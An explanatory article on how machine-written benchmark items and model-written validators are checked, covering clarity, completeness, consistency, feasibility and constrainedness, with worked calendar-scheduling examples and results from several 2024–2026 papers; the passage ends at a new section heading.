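# Quality checks for machine-generated benchmark items: code, model judges and self-checking

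## What is checked when a machine writes a test question?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question or task, along with whatever a scorer needs to mark an answer to it, is an item, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. People used to write the items, but language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now write many of them. Some of those items are unclear, contradictory or impossible. A model can lose marks on them for reasons unrelated to its ability, and the final score doesn't show when this has happened. Developers therefore check items before using them, with ordinary programs and with prompts that instruct a language model to read an item and judge it.

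The most obvious reason to have a machine write test questions is that human annotators are slow and expensive, especially when only specialists can write the questions. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that their generator, BenchMaker, takes 0.38 minutes per item running on the small model GPT-4o mini.

Benchmarks also wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when statistics can no longer separate the best models and their scores sit near the highest on record. Nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks they examined had reached that point, older ones more often. A further worry is contamination: published items end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Fresh items help with both problems. Whether machine-written ones help as much as human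 ones is less certain, since Akhtar and colleagues link expert curation to slower saturation. (They found little benefit from keeping test data private, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.)

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, late 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to write data-analysis tasks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. Each task consists of a question, some data files and a stored answer. In one task, the solver has to name the structural class of the compound CsPbBr₃ using a file of ionic radii and a file of classification rules. The stored answer is "distorted perovskite". These task sets go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5, a later model, averaged 19.5 points more than Opus 4.8 on the tasks that Opus 4.8 had written, which is an argument for a generator that developers can rerun.

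*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that assembles coding tasks from the company's private code, which public models are unlikely to have seen. Each task comes from a real change made by Meta's developers. The solver gets the change's title and summary, plus the code as it stood before the change. Engineering experts rated 30 of these tasks, with one rater per task, and called six poor. Four of the six were unclear or under-specified.

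### How BenchAgents builds an item

*BenchAgents* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024), an older and simpler system, gives the clearest list of what a check should look for. It divides the work of making a benchmark among four "agents", each of which is OpenAI's model GPT-4o with its own instructions. One of its two benchmarks, which tests calendar scheduling, is a good example of the process.

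The planning agent starts from a written description of the task, in this case finding a time when several people can meet, and produces a plan with two kinds of variable. Parameters shape the question by setting the number of participants (two to ten), the number of days (one to seven) and the earliest start time. Constraints restrict the answer by setting the meeting's length (15 to 120 minutes), ruling out weekends and requiring a buffer before and after the meeting. The plan also lists the quality checks that each item should pass and the rules for scoring replies. A human developer reads and edits the plan.

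Next, the generation agent writes code that samples values from the plan. For the calendar set, the code draws the parameters and constraints, then a candidate answer, and then participants' schedules that fit that answer. GPT-4o turns the result into a question. Each item therefore has a prompt, parameters and constraints, but the model under test receives only the prompt. The parameters and constraints form a structured record of what the prompt should contain, and several of the checks compare the prompt with this record.

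The verification agent writes those checks, as code or as prompts for GPT-4o, and applies them to every item. Code checked feasibility and constrainedness in the calendar set, but only constrainedness in the other set. An item that fails any check is excluded from the benchmark. The evaluation agent writes the code or prompts that score the answers. The developer reviews what these agents write before it runs, so the process is not fully automatic.

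Butt and colleagues made 2,000 calendar items this way. One gives two people's schedules from Monday to Wednesday and requires a 60-minute meeting with a five-minute buffer on either side. The prompt ends with a request for "the common time slot", although many slots fit, including Monday from 9:45 to 10:45 and Monday from 11:00 to 12:00.

The other benchmark, which also has 2,000 items, tests long-form writing under constraints. A typical task is to write a scientific article on underfitting, a fault in machine-learning models. The article must include at least one example of an affected model, leave out any discussion of the opposite fault, overfitting, and add a section on the limits of linear models if it discusses linear regression. Other items specify where certain content must appear, or in what order.

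Butt and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025, giving it the new subtitle *Multi-Agent Systems for Structured Benchmark Creation* and extending it to causal reasoning and tasks that involve images. Microsoft Research has also used the paper's calendar set as one of eight tasks in a comparison of nine models.

### The five properties

The 2024 paper defines five properties to check. The defective versions below all alter the two-person meeting item.

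| Property | What must hold | A defective version |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Readers can understand the text in only one relevant way | "Find a slot on Monday or Wednesday morning": Monday afternoon may or may not count |
| Completeness | The text states every constraint in the record | The record contains a five-minute buffer; the text omits it |
| Consistency | The values in the text match the record and one another | The record has 60 minutes; the text has 90 |
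| Feasibility | At least one answer satisfies all the constraints | The meeting must last five hours; the longest gap the two people share is four and a half |
| Constrainedness | The constraints narrow the possible answers enough to make the item worth asking | Two people who are free all week need 15 minutes: almost any reply is right |

These properties require different evidence. A reader can judge clarity from the text alone. To judge completeness and most aspects of consistency, the reader must compare the text with the record. For example, a prompt that doesn't mention a buffer can look fine even when the record has one that the grader will enforce. Feasibility depends on the constraints and the schedules, not on how well the text expresses them.

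Constrainedness is a number, whereas the other checks are pass or fail. Butt and colleagues call it "complexity" when they set out the framework and "constrainedness" when they describe the benchmarks. A loosely constrained item is uninformative rather than wrong, so a developer has to decide how loose is too loose. The calendar set uses the "inverse ratio" of slots that satisfy every constraint to slots in which at least one person is free. If 10 slots out of 200 qualify, the ratio *r* is 0.05, and the phrase could mean either 1 − *r* = 0.95 or 1/*r* = 20. Both readings rank the items in the same order. The writing set uses the number of constraints applied divided by the total number of constraints, which is cruder because it counts easy and hard constraints alike. Both measures serve as proxies for difficulty, and the results give this some support. As the measure rose, GPT-4o satisfied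 all the constraints less often, at least in the groups with more than ten items.

Whether an infeasible item is defective depends on whether its author intended it to be infeasible. The calendar task accepts "No common time slot available" as a reply, so an item with no solution can still be a fair question with a correct answer. Butt and colleagues describe dropping every item that fails a check, but they also report how often models recognised infeasible calendar problems, so some such problems must have stayed in for that analysis.

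The system's own feasibility checks accepted 93% of the generated calendar items and 73% of the writing items. In the writing items, GPT-4o tended to produce rules about order that clashed with rules about position. The checks may have been mistaken, so the true shares of feasible items may differ.

### Checking an item and grading an answer

The verification and evaluation agents both apply code or prompts to a list of constraints, but the verification agent checks the question and the evaluation agent grades the answers. A benchmark can have good items even if its grader is bad, or a good grader even if its items are bad. Verification happens before any model under test sees the item. For the meeting item, a feasibility check searches the schedules for at least one slot that works. Grading happens later, once for every answer. The grader tests the slot that a model proposed against the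 duration, the buffer and both schedules, then records what fraction of the constraints the answer met and whether it met them all.

Errors in a test item can still cause errors in its grading, though. In Meta's system, a language model grades each solution by comparing it with the change the developers made. The experts who reviewed the tasks also reviewed 58 of these verdicts and found five of them wrong. All five were failing marks, and Shahidi and colleagues traced them to task descriptions that left out details of the original change, such as particular values in the code. The grader marked solvers down for not guessing these details. The items were incomplete in the sense described above, and the defect became apparent only when someone examined the grading.

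### What the five properties leave out

An item can pass all five checks and still be a bad test. The most serious gap is the answer key, meaning the answer or test that the benchmark treats as correct. Most benchmarks store an answer, and it can be wrong. *AgentSuite*, a paper on auditing benchmarks for tool-using agents, counts incorrect expected answers among the hidden mistakes it targets, alongside unclear instructions and unfair scoring. BenchAgents largely avoids this problem because its grader accepts any reply that satisfies the constraints, though the grader can still be faulty. The model judges in *AutoSciBench* rated "verifiability", or whether a question has an unambiguous answer that someone could check from the data. They received the question and the data files, so a high rating means that the question has a right answer but doesn't show whether the stored answer is correct.

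A test question should also be relevant to the skill under test. On the same five-point scale, the judges gave one human-made materials-science benchmark 4.76 for verifiability but only 1.49 for usefulness to real research and 1.39 for fitness as a test of agents. The judges were two language models that had also written the competing items, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. Still, a gap of about three points shows that a question can be both verifiable and irrelevant. A less obvious problem is a question that can be answered by a shortcut. Kim and colleagues found that some of their first drafts let a solver reach the answer from a single tool output, without the reasoning the task was meant to test, and had the generator rewrite them. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), on benchmarks for agents that act in physical space, separately scores whether an item depends on the intended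 visual or spatial evidence.

Novelty is also missing from these checks. Inspecting an item by itself can't show whether it repeats another in the same set or resembles something in a model's training data. BenchAgents deals with repetition earlier, by sampling its parameters from wide ranges. Generators without such a plan have more trouble. The 2025 preprint of *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* found that items from a directly prompted model stuck to the assigned task but varied little in wording and meaning.

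### How to count a check's mistakes

A check can accept a defective item or reject a sound one, and a single figure for the check's quality doesn't show which of these errors it makes. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items and 100 are defective.

| | Check rejects | Check accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective items | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound items | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

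The catch rate is the share of defective items that the check rejects, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that it rejects, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of rejected items that are defective, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of the rejected items were therefore sound, which may not matter if new items take almost no effort to produce but matters a lot if an expert has to look at each rejected one.

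Precision depends on how often the generator produces defective items, as well as on the check. If 500 of the 1,000 items were defective and the check had the same error rates, it would reject 400 defective items and 50 sound ones, raising its precision to 89%. Accuracy, the share of all items the check classifies correctly, is even more misleading. It is 89% in the table, but accepting every item would give 90% accuracy without catching any defective ones.

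Papers also differ on whether a "positive" is a defective item or a sound one, which changes what recall and precision mean. Recall is the share of positives that a check identifies. The check in the table has a recall of 80% and a precision of 47% if positives are defective items, but 90% and 98% if they are sound items. Butt and colleagues had annotators mark an item "True" when it passed, so their positives appear to be sound items, which would make recall the share of sound items that the check keeps.

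## Which properties can a program verify?

A program can check only what is in a form it can compute with. For a machine-written item, that means the structured record behind the question and any text regular enough to convert back into a record. Code can check feasibility and constrainedness if the possible answers form a well-defined set. How well it can check completeness and consistency depends on how freely the generator words the text, and it can check very little about clarity.

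Butt and colleagues divided the checks in BenchAgents roughly along these lines:

| Property | Calendar scheduling | Constrained writing |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Model | Model |
| Completeness | Model | Model |
| Consistency | Model | Model |
| Feasibility | Code | Model |
| Constrainedness | Code | Code |

Feasibility is the only property on which the two columns differ. Code can test a meeting slot against a schedule because the slot is a day and two times, but nobody has a formal description of every possible article on underfitting. Using GPT-4o to check completeness and consistency was more of a choice, since code could have done much of that work for the calendar items.

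### Feasibility

To decide whether an item is feasible, a program needs a description of the possible answers and a test for each constraint. One answer that passes every test proves that the item is feasible. Proving that it is infeasible takes more work, because the program has to rule out every answer, either by trying them all or by using a solver that eliminates large groups at once. If the solver runs out of time, the item's feasibility remains unknown, so a validator that treats a timeout as "infeasible" will throw away sound items.

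A calendar is small enough for a program to try everything. In the two-person calendar example, both people must be free for 70 minutes in a row to fit the meeting and its buffers. Six of the windows they share are that long. If meetings can start every 15 minutes, these start times work:

| Window when both are free | Start times that fit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:30–12:30 | 9:45 to 11:15 | 7 |
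| Monday 16:00–17:15 | none | 0 |
| Tuesday 7:00–10:15 | 7:15 to 9:00 | 8 |
| Tuesday 12:15–16:00 | 12:30 to 14:45 | 10 |
| Wednesday 9:45–11:45 | 10:00 to 10:30 | 3 |
| Wednesday 13:30–18:00 | 13:45 to 16:45 | 13 |

The total is 41, so the item is feasible by a wide margin. The two people also share three windows of exactly an hour, which are long enough for the meeting but not for the buffers as well.

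A generator can also make items feasible by choosing the answer first. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test in which several AI agents negotiate meeting times, each seeing only its own calendar. Its generator reserves slots for a hidden schedule that works, then fills the calendars around it with other commitments. The hidden schedule shows that a solution exists, but finding the optimal one still required a solver, Google's CP-SAT. Butt and colleagues' calendar generator also begins with a candidate answer, yet their feasibility check rejected 7% of its items. Either the planted answer no longer worked in those finished items or the check was wrong. Planting an answer guarantees feasibility only if every later step leaves that answer intact, so it makes sense to run the check anyway.

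Some developers want infeasible items. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) contains 1,000 planning problems in Bangla, of which 256 have no solution. In one, a student has to print an exam admission card at a shop that opens at 8:00, which takes 10 minutes, and then travel for 25 minutes to the exam centre. The student can't arrive before 8:35, so the problem is solvable if the gate closes at 8:45 but not if it closes at 8:30. Masud and colleagues call an item minimally infeasible if relaxing the one constraint they meant to conflict makes it solvable. People checked this for *BANGLAPLAN*, but if a problem is stated formally, a program could check it by running a solver twice. The solver should fail with the constraint in place and succeed without it. The developer then knows that the item is impossible for the intended reason and not because of a typing error somewhere else.

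A programmer can fix a bug in any number of ways, but one valid answer is enough to prove that a coding task is feasible, and the programmer who fixed the bug has already supplied one. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that builds benchmarks from public code in this way. For a program-repair item, the system checks that a particular test fails on the faulty program, passes once the developer's fix is applied, and fails again when the fix is removed. It also submits an empty fix, which the item's scripts should reject.

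Nothing like this is available for most of the writing items. Code could still catch some impossible ones, such as those with clashing rules about order and position. A short program could find the contradiction if the record stored those rules as relations ("A comes before B", "B is in the opening paragraph", "A is in the final paragraph"), but BenchAgents stores them as sentences. Finding no contradiction wouldn't prove the item feasible, because rules about content would remain. The published example requires an article to explain underfitting without any discussion of overfitting, and checking order and position wouldn't show whether that can be done properly.

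### One answer or many

The calendar prompt asks for "the common time slot", but there are 41 if meetings start on the quarter hour and 135 if they can start every five minutes. The prompt doesn't specify which. Five-minute spacing makes the Monday window from 16:00 to 17:15 usable, with starts at 16:05 and 16:10. The task description that Butt and colleagues gave their agents defines "granularity" as the spacing of the times under consideration, but granularity isn't in the plan's list of parameters, and the question doesn't specify it.

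The omission probably does no harm here, because the grader accepts any slot that satisfies the constraints. It would matter if the item used another constraint from the plan, "high priority", which requires the first available slot. The correct answer would then be Monday at 10:00 with half-hour starts, 9:45 with quarter-hour starts, or 9:35 with five-minute starts. A validator that considered only quarter-hour starts would mark 9:35 wrong, even if the model's reasoning was correct.

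Code can detect this sort of problem once somebody has thought of it. A program can count the solutions and flag any item that has several but asks for "the" answer. It can also solve each item under two or three granularities and flag those where the correct answer changes.

*BANGLAPLAN* is stricter and requires every item to have one correct answer. Each problem has hard constraints, which define a set of valid plans. It may also have a ranked list of objectives, such as finishing as early as possible and then starting the first task as early as possible. The solver keeps the plans that do best on the top objective, then the best of those on the next, and so on. A tie-breaking rule, such as the order in which the prompt lists the tasks, determines which remaining plan is correct. The prompts also state conventions that people usually leave out, including whether the start date counts as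 day 0 and whether "three days" means 72 hours.

When a problem has a single correct answer, a program can grade a reply by comparing it with the stored plan, without a model as judge. The drawback is that the program can reject a workable plan. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model that Masud and colleagues tested, missed 13 of 1,000 problems. It proposed a wrong plan for six of the solvable problems, and three of those plans met every constraint and objective but broke a tie the wrong way. This drawback hardly matters for weak models. Of 50 wrong plans sampled from the small model Qwen3.5-2B, 49 violated a hard constraint. For the strongest models, though, the test partly measures attention to tie-breaking rules. That may be fair to measure, but it's a different skill from finding a workable plan, and Masud and colleagues acknowledge that real requests are more open-ended.

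### Completeness and consistency

The simplest way to make the text match the record is to have code generate it from a template. A template such as "Find a time for a meeting that lasts [duration] minutes" copies the duration from the record, so the number can't change. If the template has a place for every constraint, the text will include them all. The developer still has to read the template, because a mistake in it will appear in every item, but that means reading one page instead of 2,000.

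The drawback is that all the items sound the same. To vary the wording, Butt and colleagues had GPT-4o write each prompt from the parameters and constraints, but this gives up the guarantee. In their model-based checks, 4% of the calendar prompts failed on completeness and 4% on consistency.

If the calendar prompt left out the buffer, 56 slots with quarter-hour starts would seem to work, but the grader would reject 15 of them. A model that chose among the 56 at random would fail about a quarter of the time despite following the prompt. Since the other answers would pass, people reviewing the results would have little reason to suspect the item.

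Where no template is used, code can try to extract a record from the text and compare it with the original. The calendar prompts suit this fairly well. They list each person's availability as a label followed by lines such as "Tuesday: 07:00-11:45, 12:15-16:00", so a few lines of code can recover the schedules exactly, count the participants and compare both with the record. This covers Butt and colleagues' example of consistency, that the number of participants should match the number of schedules.

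The sentences around the schedules are harder to check. A crude check might search the prompt for "60 minutes" and "5 minutes", but it would accept a prompt that asked for a five-minute meeting with a 60-minute buffer. A stricter check could look for the exact phrase "a meeting that lasts 60 minutes", but it would reject "an hour-long meeting", which means the same thing. Every change to the pattern that reduces one of these errors increases the other, and a generator told to vary its wording will keep producing phrases that the pattern doesn't cover.

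The comparison also has to run in both directions. In BenchAgents, a constraint that doesn't apply has the value None, False or 0 in the record, so the check must accept text that leaves it out. A check that only looks for the record's constraints won't detect one that the generator has added. If GPT-4o wrote "find a morning slot" when the record had no such limit, every constraint in the record could still be present and correct in the text, but a model that followed the prompt would be solving a different problem from the one in the record.

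A compromise is to let code print the parts that determine the answer, such as schedules, numbers and units, and let the model write only the setting around them. Those parts are then easy to parse, and the items still vary. This doesn't work for the writing benchmark, because its constraints are sentences that a model wrote.

### Clarity

Code can look for signs that a prompt is unclear, but it can't tell whether it really is. It can find an unfilled placeholder, a number without a unit, a sentence that breaks off, or a word from a list of vague ones such as "soon" or "morning". These checks take almost no compute and catch some embarrassing mistakes. But a prompt can pass them all and still have two meanings, as the calendar example does with its start times, and a prompt flagged for "morning" may define the word in its next sentence. A person or a language model has to read the prompt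 to judge whether it is ambiguous.

### Measuring constrainedness

In the calendar example, with quarter-hour starts, at least one person is free for the whole hour in 101 slots: 30 on Monday, 35 on Tuesday and 36 on Wednesday. There are 41 feasible slots, so the ratio *r* of feasible slots to these 101 is 0.41. Constrainedness is therefore 0.59 if "inverse ratio" means 1 − *r*, or about 2.5 if it means 1/*r*.

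The word has an older technical meaning. Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (1996), in *The Constrainedness of Search*, wanted to predict whether a randomly generated problem would have a solution and how hard a program would find it to decide. They defined constrainedness, which they write as the Greek letter kappa, as

κ = 1 − log₂(*s*) / log₂(*a*)

where *a* is the number of possible answers and *s* is the expected number of correct ones. If every answer is correct, κ is 0. If the expected number of correct answers is one, κ is 1. If it's zero, κ is infinite.

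The logarithms make κ account for the size of the problem, which the plain ratio doesn't. Each possible answer can be written as a string of binary digits, so 1,024 answers need ten digits. The chance that a random string is correct is *s*/*a*, the same kind of quantity as *r*. Gent and colleagues wanted the average chance of getting each digit right, so they took the geometric mean over the digits, and κ is the negative logarithm of that mean. One correct answer among 101 and ten among 1,010 have the same ratio, 0.0099, but κ is 1 for the small problem and 0.67 for the large one.

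Putting the calendar example's numbers into both formulas shows how far they depend on the unstated start times:

| Starts allowed every | Feasible slots | Slots with someone free | *r* | 1 − *r* | 1/*r* | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 | 53 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 2.65 | 0.25 |
| 15 minutes | 41 | 101 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 2.46 | 0.20 |
| 5 minutes | 135 | 285 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 2.11 | 0.13 |

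The κ column is only an illustration. Gent and colleagues stress that κ describes an ensemble, a family of problems from the same source, rather than a single problem. This isn't much of an obstacle for a generated benchmark, because the generator's settings define the family. A developer could generate several hundred calendars with four participants and three days each, average the number of feasible slots, and compute κ for that setting.

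A more important difference is how the two measures relate to difficulty. In the problems that Gent and colleagues studied, difficulty rises and then falls as κ increases. Problems with a low κ have many solutions, so a program soon finds one, while problems with a high κ have none, which a program usually discovers quickly. The hard problems have a κ between about 0.75 and 1, where a solution may or may not exist and a program has to search for a long time to find out. BenchAgents describes no such peak for its ratio, and the natural assumption is that a higher value means a harder item.

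The 1996 theory may not apply to a calendar item anyway, because any program can easily search 101 slots. A language model that fails has probably misread a schedule, made an arithmetic mistake or forgotten the buffer, and κ doesn't measure any of those.

The writing benchmark's measure is even further from κ, because it only counts constraints and can be computed without knowing which answers would be correct. In the published underfitting item, three of the constraints are conditional. For instance, an article that mentions neural networks must give an example from deep learning. A writer can satisfy that constraint by never mentioning neural networks, but it adds as much to the count as the requirement to give three different remedies for underfitting, which no writer can avoid.

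### Does a more constrained item test more?

Models fairly consistently do worse on more constrained items. The decline that Butt and colleagues saw in GPT-4o also appeared in the other six models they tested, on both benchmarks. On the calendar items, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview held up better than the others, with similar results across levels of constrainedness, but it struggled with the most constrained writing items. Microsoft Research's later comparison, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), used the same calendar set and found that every model's accuracy dropped as constrainedness increased. The reasoning models also wrote much longer chains of reasoning for the more constrained items.

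Constraint counts give similar results in other benchmarks. *BANGLAPLAN* labels an item easy if a solver needs at most ten constraints and supporting facts, and hard if it needs more than 20. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on solvable problems was 96% for easy items and 69% for hard ones. In *WorldTravel* (2026), a trip-planning benchmark, the model GLM-4.6 produced feasible plans for 28.1% of tasks with six or seven constraints and for none with ten or eleven.

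These results support constrainedness as a proxy for difficulty, but not as a measure of it, because part of the fall in pass rate is due to chance. A solver that picked one of the 101 slots at random would be right 41% of the time, which is the value of *r*. Random guessing scores lower as *r* shrinks, so a falling pass rate doesn't by itself show that the items demand more reasoning.

Each extra participant tends to increase constrainedness by reducing the number of shared slots, but also makes the prompt longer and gives the model another schedule to track. Butt and colleagues found that performance fell steadily as the number of participants and days increased, but their results don't separate the effect of having few correct answers from the effect of having more to read. A cleaner experiment would hold prompt length fixed and change only the number of slots that work.

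Then there is the kind of constraint. Models in *WorldTravel* met requirements about how long to stay at a place 42% of the time on average, but requirements about timed entry and opening hours only 27% of the time. A count treats the two as equal. The kind of answer matters as well. When *BANGLAPLAN* ran Qwen3.5-27B without its reasoning mode, accuracy on solvable problems collapsed from 37.2% on easy items to 7.4% on hard ones, while its success at recognising impossible problems went up, from 54% to 67%. By that second figure, the "hard" items were easier. (The model was probably just answering "infeasible" more often, which it did for 41% of the solvable problems too.)

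Some highly constrained items may be defective, because each added rule can conflict with another or make it unclear how the rules combine. Butt and colleagues suspect that ambiguity about how to apply certain constraints together explains some of the models' failures. If so, part of the drop in pass rates comes from defective items that the checks missed, and a developer who kept the most constrained items to make a harder test would also be selecting for defective ones.

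Zou and colleagues avoid some of these problems by calculating difficulty from the solver's answer. They measure how much the best possible schedule would displace people's existing commitments, then divide by the number of slots the meetings take up in people's calendars. This score is still a proxy, but it at least reflects the rescheduling that even a perfect solver couldn't avoid. The agents exchanged an average of 13.3 messages per meeting on easy tasks and 16.6 on hard ones.

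### A correct record and a misleading text

A feasibility check that runs on the record would still find 41 slots if someone deleted the buffer from the calendar prompt or replaced the whole prompt with unrelated text.

Even a prompt that matches the record can allow a reading that the record excludes. The record in BenchAgents defines the buffer as time when the participants must be available, but the prompt asks only for "a buffer time of 5 minutes before and after the meeting". Both participants become available at 7:00 on Tuesday, so the validator correctly applies the record's definition when it rejects a meeting from 7:00 to 8:00, because neither is available at 6:55. A reader could reasonably think that the buffer is there to keep meetings from running into each other, and that nothing comes before the first meeting of the day. On that reading, Tuesday at 7:00 and Wednesday at 17:00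 are both valid, and there are 43 correct answers instead of 41.

BenchMeUp relies on running code more heavily than the other systems here, which makes it a useful test of how much code can verify. It builds items for four software tasks, which are repairing programs, reproducing reported bugs, tuning compilers and fixing warnings from code-analysis tools. AI agents construct each item, and the system then reruns their scripts in a fresh container, an isolated environment containing nothing that the agents left behind. Of the 198 items that the system eventually completed, 108 had failed at least one rerun, most often because a build depended on something left over in the agent's own environment. When Bouzenia and Pradel gave the same specifications to Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, using the same underlying model but without BenchMeUp, only 10 of its 200 items met all their criteria.

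BenchMeUp packaged 196 of its 198 items as runnable, and 180 met every criterion. The criteria included coming from a real source, satisfying the filters in the specification and producing the expected outcome. Bouzenia and Pradel tested for these with their own scripts, so code rather than human judgment identified the items that fell short. Most of the gap between 196 and 180 arose because the construction checks didn't cover every criterion. Several bug-reproduction items, for example, came from projects with fewer than the 20 merged code contributions that the specification required. A program can easily count contributions, but rerunning an item doesn't check that number. Runnable items can also stop working later. Existing research tools could use only 189 of the 196, partly because outside software had changed since BenchMeUp built the items.

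Bouzenia and Pradel also read 40 of the items themselves. In six, they found faults in the scripts that decide whether a submission is correct, a problem that belongs with validators written by models. Three items weren't valid examples of their task. In one, the test ran code unrelated to the reported bug. In the other two, the agent had written its own description of the problem instead of copying the original bug report. The tests in those two items run the same way under either description, so rerunning them would not have revealed the change.

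## Can a validator be trusted when a model wrote it?

A program gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same item, but the quality of that verdict depends on how well the program defines a sound item or a correct answer. Models now write many of these programs. GPT-4o wrote the calendar search in BenchAgents, and AI agents wrote BenchMeUp's scripts, which were sometimes faulty.

### One misreading, several files

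Suppose a model writing calendar items mistakes the buffer for a gap between meetings, although the buffer is meant to be time when everyone must be available. The prompt it writes will describe a gap, and its feasibility check will accept a meeting at 7:00, when everyone's availability begins. If the model also writes a test for the check, the test may well expect the check to accept a 7:00 meeting. The item, the validator and the test then agree because they share the same error.

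*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the same problem in software, where a model writes a program and its tests from a single interpretation of the specification. Having a second model write the tests helps only if it can't pick up the first model's interpretation, for example from its code or notes.

In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced such a failure on purpose by adding a misleading sentence to the descriptions of programming tasks and leaving the hidden tests unchanged. For each task, a model wrote 64 candidate programs and a set of tests, and the candidate that did best on those tests became the final answer. In one task, the false premise was that a list was sorted. The winning program assumed that every number after the first even one was also even. None of the model's tests used a list in mixed order, so the mistake went unnoticed,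 although a correct program was among the 64.

The false premises generally made the tests worse. Across three sizes of the Qwen model, the share of tests that included a counterexample to the premise fell by 10 to 19 percentage points, with the biggest drop in the largest model. In the main comparison, which used the smallest Qwen model, writing more tests raised the share of tasks solved only from 77.0% to 78.0%, while a separate review that didn't depend on the premise raised it to 81.8%. Because He and colleagues planted the premises, their experiment doesn't measure how often models misread ordinary tasks.

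Sion and April looked for shared misreadings in three small software services and found none. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a correct program every time, but its tests caught only 85.1% of 46 faults planted in working versions of the services. The same model caught 95.4% when it started a new conversation, wrote tests from the specification alone, and only then read the code and added more tests. GPT-5.5 caught 85.1% in the same role. Because the experiment used only one model from each company, it can't separate the effect of changing companies from a difference in ability.

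In 91% of the runs that started from the specification, the model also listed at least one question that the specification left open. A benchmark developer could use such a list to find unclear items before anyone writes a validator for them.

Showing a model faulty code seems to make its checks worse. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models received a written requirement and a program that violated it, and had to write a formal specification of what the program should do. Only a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax exposed the fault.

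A model can also interpret a task correctly and still translate it wrongly into code. *ORSMT* (2026) compares the constraints that models wrote for optimisation problems with the code in the same response. Among 951 pairs that a solver could fully compare, the code added a restriction in 546 and dropped one in 415, and in some pairs it did both. The equivalent in a generated benchmark would be a validator that enforces different rules from those in the structured record.

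### How well models write validators

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 19 models write validators for 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks for AI agents. Of these, 95 ask for the right calls to software tools, 80 mostly ask an agent to bring a simulated environment (such as a shop's order system) into the right state, and 47 ask for a repair to real code. The model sees what a solver would see and writes a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any proposed solution. Yin and colleagues ran each program on hidden cases, which totalled 4,993 (1,566 valid solutions and 3,427 invalid ones). The valid solutions included a reference solution for each task, 840 variations in presentation and 504 solutions that took a different route.

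For each task, they calculated the percentage of valid solutions that the validator accepted and the percentage of invalid ones that it rejected. They averaged each over all the tasks, giving *A* for acceptance and *R* for rejection. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, and the benchmark's score is a rescaled version:

balanced accuracy = (*A* + *R*) / 2

score = 2 × balanced accuracy − 100 = *A* + *R* − 100

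A perfect validator scores 100, and one that gives the same verdict every time scores 0. A validator that always answered FAIL would get 69% on ordinary accuracy. Crashes and timeouts earn no credit, so a score can fall as low as −100.

The table gives six of the 19 results. (Some scores differ by 0.1 from the sum of the rounded percentages.)

| Model | Valid solutions accepted (%) | Invalid solutions rejected (%) | Score |
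|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4 | 83.3 | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 10.6 |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. They rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions and accepted 21% to 70% of valid ones. The gap was small for tool calls, where the models accepted 79% of valid solutions on average, but they accepted only 40% for code repairs and 28% for the simulated environments.

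The software that runs the model also affects its score. The main comparison used the same agent program, Pi, for every model. Switching to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 54.0 to 66.2, the best result of any combination, while switching to Codex cut GPT-5.6 Sol's from 52.9 to 26.2. Telling GPT-6 Astra to reason harder changed its total by less than 1.5 points either way.

In the detailed records of nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from validators that answered FAIL to every case of their task. These validators also score 100% on rejecting invalid solutions, so the rejection percentages in the table partly reflect programs that can't tell valid solutions from invalid ones.

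In one set of runs, GPT-6 Astra's validators accepted every valid solution on 135 tasks, none on 71 and only some on 16. Testing each validator on one solution known to be valid would have exposed the 71 that accepted none.

### The bank-card validator

In one task, an agent working for a bank has to submit a credit-card application and record the reason for a closure. The agent may look up the customer's dispute history, which changes nothing in the bank's records. GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code, wrote a validator with a list of permitted operations but left this lookup off the list. The validator therefore treated the lookup as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid solutions, since each included it.

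GPT-6 Astra had tried to test the validator on a solution it treated as correct, but the test failed because the model had already used up its allowed runs in the simulated bank. It submitted the validator anyway, with a note that this testing was incomplete. Even if the test had run properly, it couldn't have exposed the faulty list, because the solution also left out the lookup.

In other cases, a faulty validator passed its self-tests. One validator for a repair to Django, a web framework, rejected any change to files named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such changes. The model's test solution edited a different file, so the validator accepted it, but it rejected all four valid solutions in the hidden set.

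Yin and colleagues found that 16 of the validators GPT-6 Astra wrote rejected valid solutions because they enforced rules the tasks didn't contain. Eight had passed self-tests that used only solutions the extra rule allowed. The other eight had never accepted a complete solution during testing. The researchers chose these examples to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

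### From answers to items

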